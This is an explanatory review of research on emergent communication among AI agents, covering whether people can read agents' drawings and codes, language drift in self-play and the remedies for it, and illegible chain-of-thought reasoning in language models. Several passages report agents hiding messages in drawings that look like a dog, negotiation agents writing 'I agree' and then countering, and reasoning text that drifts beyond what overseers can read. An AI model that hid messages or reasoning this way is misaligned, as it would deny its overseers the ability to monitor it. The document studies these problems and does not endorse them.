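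### Drawings made to win a game

Drawings give people a better chance of understanding a message than symbols do. In *Learning to Draw* (2021), Mihai and Hare trained a sender to draw a photograph with 20 straight black lines, and a receiver to use the drawing to pick out the photograph. The drawing program was differentiable, so the receiver's error could pass back through the lines to the sender.

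Some agents trained only to win, while others also had to make drawings that resembled the photograph. For the second group, the program passed the drawing and the photograph through the same vision network and penalised differences between their activations at five layers.

Six people then played the receiver's part for 150 rounds each, with ten photographs per round. Another six played the same rounds but saw the correct answer after each guess. The table gives the percentage of targets found, which would be 10% with random guessing. In the last two rows, the ten photographs all came from different classes, such as ships and horses.

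| Training | Lines | Agents | People | People with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 20 | 100 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Game and resemblance | 20 | 93.3 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| Game and resemblance | 50 | 100 | 37.2 | 42.8 |
| Game and resemblance, different classes | 20 | 83.3 | 23.9 | 32.2 |
| Game and resemblance, different classes | 50 | 90.0 | 38.9 | 41.7 |

The first row is the clearest case of agents communicating perfectly in a way that people cannot follow. Participants chose a photograph of the right class 15 percent of the time. Because photographs in this game could share a class, random choice would be right about 19 percent of the time if the ten classes were equally common. The result gives no sign that participants recognised anything in the drawings, although Mihai and Hare suggest that people could at least recognise the class of object better than the exact photograph.

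Feedback may have helped a little. Mihai and Hare report that the rise in correct answers from 8.3 to 13.9 percent is highly significant (p < 0.0001). But those percentages correspond to 15 and 25 correct answers out of 180, and counting each answer once gives a p-value of about 0.09. The 25 correct answers are only seven more than guessing would produce. Mihai and Hare note that 30 rounds of each game may be too few to learn an agent's strategy, so the study can't show that the drawings are unlearnable.

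With 20 lines, the resemblance penalty raised people's score substantially, to 38.3 percent. Their gain over chance was about a third of the agents', and they chose the right class 55.6 percent of the time. There is no score for people interpreting other people's drawings, so it is hard to say how much better they could have done. Even a person might not be able to draw a recognisable horse with 20 straight lines.

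This training used no human drawings or words, but the vision network had learned from photographs labelled by people. Mihai and Hare ask whether the readable drawings depend on those labels, and propose repeating the experiment with a network trained without them. The choice of layer also matters, because the drawings were unrecognisable when the penalty used only one of the network's first two sets of features, even though the agents still succeeded.

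A drawing that resembles a familiar object can also mislead people. In another experiment, Mihai and Hare made their agents produce drawings that looked like one particular dog, whatever the photograph showed. The agents still communicated about photographs of faces, presumably through small differences between the drawings. A person would see a dog each time and miss the message.

Drawings may also become harder to read with use. *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (2021) studies agents whose sketches turn into abstract symbols as they play, much as human pairs develop private conventions in Pictionary. Results from testing drawings at one point in training may therefore not apply to later drawings.

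### Giving orders to a navigation agent

In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) took the place of the agent that sends messages. Their agents moved around a simulated room and carried out tasks such as going to a particular object. One agent, the Guide, learned to imitate an expert's moves. Its network had to compress everything it had computed into two tokens, each w0, w1 or w2, before choosing its next move. A new agent, the Learner, then received the Guide's two tokens at every step, along with its own view of the room.

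To learn the code, Mul and colleagues counted which action followed each of the nine possible messages. They then replaced the Guide's messages with their own. Sending "w0 w0" four times made the Learner turn in a full circle on the spot, and a longer sequence made it walk in a loop. They also sent 500 messages chosen at random from those that strongly predicted an action. The Learner took the expected action 76 percent of the time in a room with one object and 72 percent in a room with several.

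These figures lack a baseline for how often the Learner would have made the expected move anyway. If it ignored the messages and divided its time equally between turning left, turning right and moving forward, it would appear to obey a third of the time, so the result is probably well above chance. It is also close to a best case, because Mul and colleagues tested the Learner at the point in training when messages influenced it most. On most tasks, that influence declined as the Learner gained experience.

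The design of the Guide made this protocol unusually easy to read. There were only nine messages, one for each step, and the Guide had to choose its next move from the message alone. Each message therefore had to identify a move, and anyone can see the moves in a log of the game. Matching messages to the moves that follow them would not work for a protocol about distant objects or plans, where a message's effect might appear many steps later.

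The meaning is still not completely settled, because the Guide also tended to send particular messages when the target was on the left, on the right or straight ahead. A message could therefore mean "turn left" or "the target is on your left", and a Learner that turns left is consistent with both. The dictionary is also specific to one Guide. For the Guide trained on the simplest task, "w0 w0" always went with one action, but for a Guide trained on a harder task, it always went with another.

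Mul and colleagues showed that researchers can work out such a code from records, but they recruited no participants, so they did not show that a newcomer would understand it. Still, the messages contained no human words, and reading them required only counting.

### A map with one label missing

In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can interpret an unfamiliar message from its position among familiar ones. Their sender saw a photograph from one of ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, and sent one of ten tokens. Each token was a point in a square, and the agents could move the points during training. Random noise shifted the point on its way to the receiver, which had to pick out the sender's photograph from a pair that included one from another class.

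A correct choice scored 1, confusing two animals or two vehicles scored 0.75, and confusing an animal with a vehicle scored 0. Since noise makes nearby points easy to confuse, the agents did best if they put the animals close together and the vehicles somewhere else.

Participants saw a map of nine points, eight with English labels and one without. They also saw two photographs, an animal and a vehicle, from the two classes missing from the labels. They had to decide which photograph the unlabelled point referred to, so guessing would score 50 percent. Across maps from five separately trained pairs of agents, participants were right 70 percent of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

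Tucker and colleagues collected 2,093 answers from 253 online workers. Of these, 1,496 were about the agents' maps and 597 were about a comparison map, which placed the English class names according to vectors from a language model. People scored 66 percent on the comparison map, so the agents' arrangement was at least as easy to interpret as one based on English, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

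People scored between 70 and 79 percent on four of the agents' maps, but only 49 percent on the fifth. The agents that produced the fifth map had never reached a high reward or separated animals from vehicles. Without this map, the average rises to about 75 percent and the advantage over the English map becomes significant. Dropping a result after seeing it is risky, but here the agents' low rewards would have revealed the problem before anyone saw the map.

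The task was also fairly easy. Every question was a choice between an animal and a vehicle, so participants only had to see which group the point was closer to. The result is no evidence that they could have told an unlabelled cat from an unlabelled dog.

Human categories shaped these messages at several stages. The agents received the photographs as processed by a network trained to classify them into the ten classes. Tucker and colleagues also found it hard to get agents to communicate in this game, so they added a training signal that pushed the sender towards a different token for each class. The reward also separated animals from vehicles. The agents worked out for themselves only where to put the points, and even that followed largely from the reward.

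In a second experiment, 51 workers wrote 1,257 descriptions of photographs, and a language model turned each one into a vector of three numbers for the receiver. The agents had trained with 100 examples that paired photographs with vectors for English class names. For each test photograph, the program picked a description written for any image of the same class. The receiver found the target 70 percent of the time for classes in its training, but only 56 percent of the time for two classes absent from it. With the sender's own messages, it scored 93 and 66 percent.

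In the guessing test by Lazaridou and colleagues, where people also beat chance, the sender had trained on the names of objects. Mihai and Hare's successful drawings had to resemble photographs, and Tucker and colleagues used class labels. None of these experiments showed that recruited participants could clearly understand, without help, messages that agents had developed for reward alone. Only Mihai and Hare's game with no resemblance penalty tested such messages directly, and it had twelve participants.

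### Limiting the complexity of colour words

Researchers can also push a protocol towards human language without giving the agents any human words. Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, train agents to maximise

λ_U U − λ_I D − λ_C I.

U (utility) is the reward from the game. D measures how badly a separate network reconstructs the sender's observation from its message, so a low D means an informative message. I, the mutual information between the sender's observations and its messages, measures the complexity of the protocol. The three λ values weight the terms.

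Suppose four colours are equally common, and the receiver only has to tell warm colours from cool ones. Two words, which carry 1 bit, are enough for a perfect reward. The penalty on D favours a word for each colour, which takes 2 bits, while the penalty on I favours fewer words. The idea of balancing the two comes from research on human languages, whose colour words seem to convey nearly as much as possible for their complexity.

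In a colour game in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), agents merged some of their colour words, such as those for yellow and orange, as the penalty on complexity increased. The agents also used similar messages for similar colours. The distance between two colours accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the distance between their message vectors, compared with 76 percent for agents that used unrelated symbols.

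They then compared the agents with speakers of 110 languages and looked for the agent whose colour naming was closest to each language. To find a similar system for every language, they had to vary the penalty on complexity. This comparison is more relevant to whether agents and people share categories than a test in which agents copy English, because the agents never saw the languages' colour words. But the agents received each colour as coordinates in a space designed to match human perception, so human judgements of similarity were built into their input. Picking the closest agent for each language also makes a good match easier to find.

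All these agents played only with each other, so the similarity doesn't show that a person could use their words. A follow-up, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022), reports that such constraints improve interaction between humans and agents, but it used simulated English speakers.

### Agents that imitate a language model's messages

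In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) trained agents to send vectors that resemble the embeddings of whole English sentences. Their method, LangGround, first has language models play a team game and write messages to each other. It stores each message with what its writer saw and did. New agents then learn the game by reinforcement learning and communicate in vectors of 256 numbers. Their training adds a penalty of 1 − cos(c, h), where c is an agent's vector and h is the embedding of the stored sentence for the same situation and action. To translate a vector, LangGround looks up the stored sentence with the most similar embedding.

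Li and colleagues measured "human interpretability" by comparing the agents' messages with the language models' sentences. Cosine similarity was about 0.8 higher than for agents without this training, and BLEU was 42 to 52 points higher. The agents successfully imitated the language models, but no person read the messages. The translations will always be fluent because a language model wrote each one.

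A fluent translation can still give the wrong location. Li and colleagues tested agents that hunted prey on a grid, using four prey locations that were missing from training. For prey at (1,1), the average cosine similarity was 0.81, but the published example puts the prey at (1,0). For prey at (3,3), the average was 0.78, and the example gives the right location. An error in one coordinate barely changes cosine similarity, although it could matter more to a teammate than the rest of the sentence.

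The messages also depend on how many situations the stored sentences cover. On a larger grid, Li and colleagues provided sentences for only some situations and tested the agents in the rest. Similarity in the untrained situations was 0.67 when sentences covered three quarters of all situations, 0.30 when they covered half, and 0.19 when they covered a quarter. The agents could extend English to new situations only when the sentences covered most situations.

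Li and colleagues used a language model in place of a human teammate and paired it with two trained agents. In the easier hunting game, teams with LangGround agents needed an average of 8.5 steps, compared with 10.3 for teams whose agents used a protocol unrelated to English. When the hunters could see only their own square, the averages were 15.5 and 17.5. Each average comes from 24 games of widely varying lengths, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In a search-and-rescue game, the LangGround teams were slower, at 23.2 steps against 20.3. A language model that reads English well is also likely to do better than a person, who might be slower, lose patience or overlook a coordinate.

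More recent methods also rely on human language during training. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) train agents to describe what they observe in natural language and to interpret such descriptions. They report that these agents outperform agents with emergent protocols and are better at interacting with people. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) compress messages into discrete symbols and use data from a language model to align them with human concepts. Training with human language may be the practical choice for anyone who wants to work with such agents. But because the training includes human categories, people's ability to read the messages would be little evidence that agents find those categories on their own. The same applies to agents that start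 with English. People have played with these agents too, and their words can lose their usual meanings under further training.

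## How English drifts when agents are trained by self-play

To get readable messages, researchers can first train agents to imitate English text written by people, then have them practise a task with each other, which is called self-play. The reward in self-play depends only on whether the task succeeds. The agents usually get better at the task, but their English often gets worse.

### Why the reward does not protect a word's meaning

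Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which of two blocks, one red and one blue, is the target. Both agents learned the words "red" and "blue" from people. If both swapped the two words during self-play, they would still earn the same reward.

| Agents' usage | Red target | Blue target | Agents' success | Success of an English-speaking receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | "red" | "blue" | 100% | 100% |
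| Swapped | "blue" | "red" | 100% | 0% |

However, a swap only helps if both agents make it. Let s be the probability that the sender uses the English word for a colour, and r the probability that the receiver takes a word in its English sense. They succeed if both follow English or both swap, so their success rate is sr + (1 − s)(1 − r). Increasing s changes this rate by 2r − 1 times the increase, so the sender does better by using English more often when r is above one half, and by swapping more often when r is below one half. Agents that know "red" and "blue" well will therefore tend to keep their English meanings. Words are more likely to drift if the agents learned them poorly, or if the practice task covers subjects that were rare in the human data.

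Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, saw both effects in a toy game. Objects had five properties with five possible values each, and an artificial language had one word for each of the 25 values. The agents learned this language from only ten objects and used the right word about 65 percent of the time on new ones. Practising for reward alone made them use more of the words correctly. But by the end the receiver identified more properties than the sender named correctly, so some wrong words still conveyed the right value. In one case, word 22 started as the most likely word for its value, but word 21 gradually replaced it.

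### The negotiation agents of 2017

The best-known case of drift comes from Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls by chatting in English. Each agent had a different, private set of point values for the items, totalling 10 for the whole collection, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised negotiating to score more points.

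At the end of July 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots because they had invented their own language. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The stories quoted a conversation in which a bot called Alice wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words. That conversation is not in the paper, but Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* quotes it from a 20 June article in The Atlantic.

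Lewis and colleagues treat the drift as a practical problem and cover it in a few lines. When both agents learned from practice, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers let only one agent learn and kept its partner as a fixed imitation of the human negotiators. After every four updates to increase reward, they also gave the learning agent one update on human dialogues.

Mike Lewis, the first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project had not been shut down. The team had stopped some experiments because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and it rewarded correct English in later ones. The Register also corrected the scare stories, but attributed the odd language to a software bug. Dhruv Batra, another team member, instead said in an interview quoted by Snopes that it arose because the agents got no reward for sticking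 to English. He suggested that agents might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. The paper doesn't test whether Alice's repetitions had that kind of meaning.

The published agents wrote fluent English, and few of the people who negotiated with them seemed to realise that they were talking to machines. One measure of the agents' drift is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts people's actual words less accurately. It rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 with practice. Practice also raised an agent's score against the imitation agent from 5.4 to 7.1 points. Against people, however, its score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5 to 67.3 percent.

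Lewis and colleagues blame the lost deals largely on aggressive tactics, such as repeating the same demand in different words. Agents that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each turn sometimes opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. This habit looks more like drift, because the sentences were good English but "I agree" no longer meant that the agent agreed.

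### Grammar, meaning and use

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. In their referential game, the messages were English sentences and the images were pairs of cartoon scenes showing two children, Mike and Jenny.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. After training for reward, one speaker described a picture of a campsite as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. To detect such drift, Lazaridou and colleagues calculated the log probability of each message under a language model trained on ordinary captions. The average was −8.6 for a speaker trained only to write captions and −442 for the one that repeated "camping".

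In semantic drift, a sentence may be grammatical, but its words no longer fit the picture. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift by scoring messages with a model that also sees the target picture, and by counting how many words each message shares with human captions of that picture. Broken grammar also lowers these scores, so a low score indicates semantic drift alone only if the sentences are fluent.

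Pragmatic drift is a change in how partners use and interpret sentences, which may still be fluent and true. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the agent listener chose correctly. The agents may have used the sentence to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target picture was darker. No program that examines only the sentence and the target can detect this. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore compare the agent listener's success with people's and treat a higher score for the agent as a sign of pragmatic drift.

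### What happened when people listened

People gave 400 answers for each speaker. The table shows the percentage of correct choices between similar pictures, where guessing would score 50%.

| How the speaker learned | Agent listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98 | 50 |
| Captions only | 77 | 78 |
| Captions, then reward | 82 | 62 |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
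| Reward and captions together, captions weighted 0.1 | 94 | 71 |
| Reward and captions together, equal weights | 90 | 69 |

The speaker that had never learned English worked best with an agent listener but was useless to people. Self-play after caption training raised the agent listener's score by five points but lowered people's by sixteen. A KL penalty, which penalizes the speaker for departing from the captioning model's word probabilities, prevented less than half of that loss. All four speakers whose language models were trained on the reward were worse partners for people than the plain captioning model, which was trained without distractors.

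To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target. Its messages were therefore always fluent and true, and it could learn only which caption to choose. When training could change only this choice, the agent listener scored 88 percent and people scored 92 percent. When training could also change both agents' vision networks, the agent listener's score rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent. The agents had added private meanings to the captions, which remained nearly as useful to people as before.

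Comparing the scores of agent and human listeners can fail to reveal drift, because agents may understand ordinary English less well than people do. When the speaker always sent the human caption that best distinguished the target, people scored 87 percent and the agent listener trained with that speaker scored 73 percent. A speaker could drift quite far from such captions before the agent scored higher than people.

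### French to German by way of English

In the picture game, a message can differ from the captions and still be good English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) presents a game in which drift is easier to measure. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and another translates that English into German. Both agents first learned to translate using transcripts of TED talks, then practised on picture captions that exist in all three languages.

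The German agent trained on the correct German sentence. The French agent's reward was the log probability that the German agent gave to that sentence, so no part of the reward measured the English message passed between them. Lee and colleagues kept the human English captions for testing and measured drift by the BLEU score of the agents' English against those captions. They also capped each English message at the length of the French sentence, because the French agent otherwise tended to repeat the same word.

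To limit drift, they tried adding two terms to the reward:

log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(picture | English).

The second term comes from a language model and rewards fluent English. The third comes from a network trained to match pictures with captions and rewards English that identifies the picture belonging to the French sentence. β₁ and β₂ set the weights.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
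|---|---|---|
| None after the TED talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With a language model of Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With a language model of Wikipedia and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With a language model of captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With a language model of captions and pictures | 26.24 | 27.86 |

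When the agents were trained on the task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score improved by eight points. One English message began "a old teaching", where the human caption had "an old man", and ended with "table" six times in a row. Yet the German agent correctly wrote "ein älterer mann". In one run, the French agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose human caption contained "child". No training text used "punk" this way, so the agents must have settled on it during practice.

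The language model could not prevent such substitutions, because its term depends only on the English sentence and not on the French. A fluent sentence about the wrong thing therefore scores as well as an accurate one. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a message about two elephants and a lion that comes out as "democracy is a political system". In practice, the task reward kept the messages from straying that far.

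The effect shows up when the words are sorted by type. On sentences from the TED talks, agents trained only for the task reproduced 57 percent of the articles and other determiners in the human translation. With a language model this rose to 72 percent, but nouns went only from 38 to 39 percent, and adjectives fell from 32 to 21. Adding pictures brought adjectives back to 33 percent and raised verbs from 18 to 26. In the old man example, the language model made the message more fluent, though it still began "a old man" and left out that the jacket was black. The version with pictures included the colour.

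Lee and colleagues found no case like "punk" when they used both additions. But pictures raised the BLEU score of the English by only about one or two points, much less than the language model did. Training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia helped more than adding pictures. Each score is an average over three runs that often differed by a point or more, so the size of the benefit from pictures is uncertain. The method also needs a picture for every practice sentence, which makes it unusable for most subjects.

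### Replaying human data

A more general remedy is to keep training on human text during practice. At each step, the training program minimises

L = L_task + α L_human,

where L_task is the loss on the task and L_human is the average of −log p for each word in a sample of the original human data. The weight α determines how much the human data counts. Lewis and colleagues did something similar by alternating the two kinds of update.

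Lu and colleagues point out that replay and the language-model reward are related to KL divergence in opposite directions. Replay penalises agents for giving low probability to sentences that people write, while the language-model reward penalises them for writing sentences that are improbable under the language model. An agent that always wrote "a man in a jacket" would do well on the language-model reward but badly on replay.

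They tested replay in the French-English-German game. The last column of the table shows how often a separate network found the right picture among 20 from the English message, where guessing would score 5 percent. Seeded iterated learning, in the last row, is their own method.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the TED talks | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
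| Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Replay, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Replay, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Replay, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

With a low α, the English still drifted a lot. With a high α, the English improved slightly but the German suffered. An α of 1 looks like a good compromise at the point in training when the German was best, which is when Lu and colleagues took each row. In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues found that the English score collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps of replay. A larger α delayed the collapse but also lowered the German score.

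They suspect that the two losses came into conflict. For most of training, the changes that would reduce one loss were on average unrelated to those that would reduce the other. When the English collapsed, they began to point in opposite directions. The human data came from TED talks and the task from captions, so improving on one could make the other worse. Replay therefore needs human text that suits the task. It also needs more computing time. On the team's hardware, 200,000 steps took 24 hours with replay and 17 with the task reward alone.

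### Seeded iterated learning

Seeded iterated learning borrows from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the one before. It starts with two student agents that have learned English and repeats the following steps.

1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together for task reward. In the translation game this took 4,000 steps.
3. Let the teacher translate French sentences into English, and train the student to imitate those translations for 200 steps.
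4. Train the student that reads English for 300 steps on the other student's messages, so that it gets used to them.
5. Discard the teachers and start again with the new students.

The teachers' English drifts a little in step 2. The short imitation in step 3 is supposed to pass on regular patterns that occur in many sentences and leave out one-off habits such as a string of full stops. There is some evidence for this. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. In the toy game, when the student copied the teacher's full word probabilities for a long time, it also picked up the drifted habits, so the method protected the language less well.

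Seeded iterated learning repeatedly removes drift but not its cause. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with the task reward alone, the English score dropped sharply each time. The method took only 18 hours for 200,000 steps and had the best German score in the table. But students see no human text after the start, and in the follow-up these agents became worse than replay agents at predicting human translations.

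An English score close to the starting point also doesn't guarantee good sentences, because the starting point was poor. The human caption for one picture was "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall". Before practice, the French agent translated it as "a man named after a rock man". After seeded iterated learning, the agent translated it as "a man that the datawall of the datad".

In a study with 22 people, participants preferred the method's translations to the starting agent's in 60 percent of comparisons when they could see the French original and 41 percent when they could not. Neither result is statistically significant. They clearly preferred the starting agent's English to that of agents trained only for task reward, choosing it in 75 percent of comparisons with the French and 84 percent without it.

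The follow-up combined the two remedies by adding the replay loss to the teacher's training in step 2, while the student still only imitated. The combination avoided the late collapse, had the highest English score at the end of training and did about as well in German as the other two methods. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, but not as well as replay. Like replay, it needed the human data and took 24 hours. Mixing human sentences into the student's training data instead was unstable, and its best results were worse.

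### Choosing sentences from a frozen model

Another approach keeps the reward from changing the language model at all. In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioning model on human captions and then froze it. For each target, the model generated 20 captions, and a small second network, called a reranker, used both pictures to choose one. Only the reranker learned from the reward.

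Their best reranker scored each caption as

p(target | caption, both pictures) × p(caption | target).

The first factor is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target. The second comes from the frozen model and favours captions that suit the picture. People found the target 86 percent of the time with this speaker and 78 percent with the plain captioning model. The agent listener scored 83 percent. This was the only kind of reward training that clearly helped people.

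With a different reranker, the agent listener reached 92 percent but people reached only 81. That reranker also selected "the tent is in the tree", because a frozen model can propose false captions and the reranker can learn to rank them higher. Freezing the model therefore protects grammar much better than meaning or use.

Reranking requires the model to generate 20 sentences for every message and can only choose among them. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do badly with a general language model, because few of the sentences would suit the situation.

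The listener can also be frozen, as Lewis and colleagues froze their negotiating partner. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, then froze it and used it to reward new speakers. This raised people's score from 81 to 86 percent for the second reranker and from 69 to 75 for the speaker with the KL penalty, but lowered it from 71 to 68 for the speaker that learned captions and the game together. Because a frozen listener doesn't change, the two agents can't develop new meanings together, but the speaker can still learn the listener's quirks. The second reranker scored 93 percent with the frozen listener, seven points more than with people.

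### Which remedies are still in use

These results are dated in one respect, because they came from small networks that had barely learned English before self-play began. Developers still use self-play with much larger language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists debate, negotiation and contests between attackers and defenders as uses, and notes that invented protocols are usually unwanted in these uses.

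In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the 2017 negotiation game. The model played 500 games against itself, trained on the dialogues with above-average scores, and repeated this up to ten times. Changing both sides together had ruined the English of the 2017 agents, but this time the gains carried over to games with people. The model's average score with human partners rose from 0.8 to 4.9 when it played for its own points, and from 4.6 to 11.6 in a cooperative version where both players receive the sum of their points.

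Much of this gain came from learning the rules, since the untrained model reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8 percent of games. Liao and colleagues did not measure drift directly, but their results show signs of specialisation. In the cooperative version, the model's scores with people began to fall before the tenth round. When each player gained only what the other lost, the model got better at reaching deals with itself but routinely failed to reach them with people.

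Their procedure resembles seeded iterated learning because the model imitates complete dialogues and the reward only determines which ones. It also resembles reranking because it selects from sentences the model already produces. Both ideas have therefore survived under other names. The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a frozen earlier version, has also survived and is now common in training language models on human preferences. Grounding in pictures and the full teacher-student cycle are harder to find in current training.

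In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) treat the "red" and "blue" problem in general terms. They consider a model that writes some text and then an answer, and is rewarded only if the answer is correct. They define drift as the KL divergence from the way people would write both to the way the model does. They prove that such a reward puts no upper limit on drift, whereas training on a fixed collection of texts does. This is consistent with the results from replay. Lee and colleagues' game likewise rewarded only the final output, not the intermediate English.

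Sullivan and Koller also prove that, for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward, and conclude that one cannot limit drift without limiting reward. This doesn't show that keeping text readable must reduce reward, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as language, and they acknowledge that the divergence can lie entirely in the answers. People sometimes answer wrongly, for example, so a model that is always right gives zero probability to some things people write. Its drift is then infinite, even if every sentence is perfect English.

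It also concerns the best possible model, which training may never reach. In Lee and colleagues' game, keeping the English from drifting raised the German score from 24.51 to as much as 28.08, probably because the agents had fewer useless messages to try. But the trade-off can occur in practice. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1, where a penalty for mixing languages made the model's written reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

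## Drift in the written reasoning of language models

A language model's English can also drift when it has no partner. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often in thousands of words. This chain of thought resembles a message because the model writes it and then uses it as input for the answer. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks only the final answer. As in the French-English-German game, the reward does not require the intermediate text to remain ordinary English.

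In a referential game, the receiver is a separate agent with its own view of the world, and it lacks something that the sender knows. A language model's written reasoning differs mainly in that the same network writes the text and uses it. The network has the question available both times, so it may not need the text at all. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning contributes to them, or that someone else could check it. Strange wording could therefore be a private code or just filler, and researchers have to change the text to find out which.

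### Switching between Chinese and English

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known early case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model rewarded in training for correct answers and for following a fixed layout. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for US school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, while the reasoning gradually mixed languages more without it. The reward made the reasoning more readable, and performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

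Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted language switches in answers to 500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model trained this way, switched in 77.4 percent of its answers to problems in Chinese and 0.6 percent of its answers to problems in English. A related model without this training switched in 8.8 percent of its answers to the Chinese problems. R1-Zero switched in 10.9 percent and R1 in 27.1 percent, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. Li and colleagues think this discrepancy may have arisen because they always took the model's most probable next token.

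Blocking English words in QwQ's answers to the Chinese problems lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but it improved accuracy on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. One reason to switch to English is precision. For example, the model writes "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, where the Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model trained to reason only in Chinese would do worse, because QwQ already relies on English.

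The amount of mixing also depends on the language and the difficulty of the problem. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one open model kept to English or Russian at every level of difficulty, while its consistency in other languages fell rapidly as problems got harder. Someone who knows both languages can still follow mixed reasoning. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

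### Passages that people cannot read

OpenAI's models have produced stranger text. One contributor to *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and argues that an efficient code would not repeat "disclaim". On this view, o3's writing changed simply because nothing rewarded the model for continuing to write like a person.

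Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has read much of this usually hidden reasoning. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that Schoen found words such as "vantage" and "illusions" became much more common during training. Schoen estimates that they had roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise unclear. "Craft" was easier to interpret because it tended to appear when the model moved from reasoning to composing the answer. A translator could work out the meaning of that word from when it occurs, as with a symbol in an emergent protocol.

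Some unusual writing looks efficient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing unfamiliar games. The model devised a compact algebraic notation for the objects, their interactions and the order of its planned moves. The notation is far from ordinary English, but the testers could tell what it recorded.

Researchers disagree about whether unreadable passages contribute to a model's answers. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, in which removing such passages considerably reduced accuracy, and infer that the text was still useful to the model. But some of the loss could have occurred because the deleted passages also contained ordinary steps or because the gaps disrupted the model's reasoning.

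A later experiment casts doubt on some of the unreadable text. Jose ran DeepSeek-R1 through a commercial provider three times on each of 100 difficult science questions and used another language model to grade how illegible the reasoning was. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different provider.

| | Jose's provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
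| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
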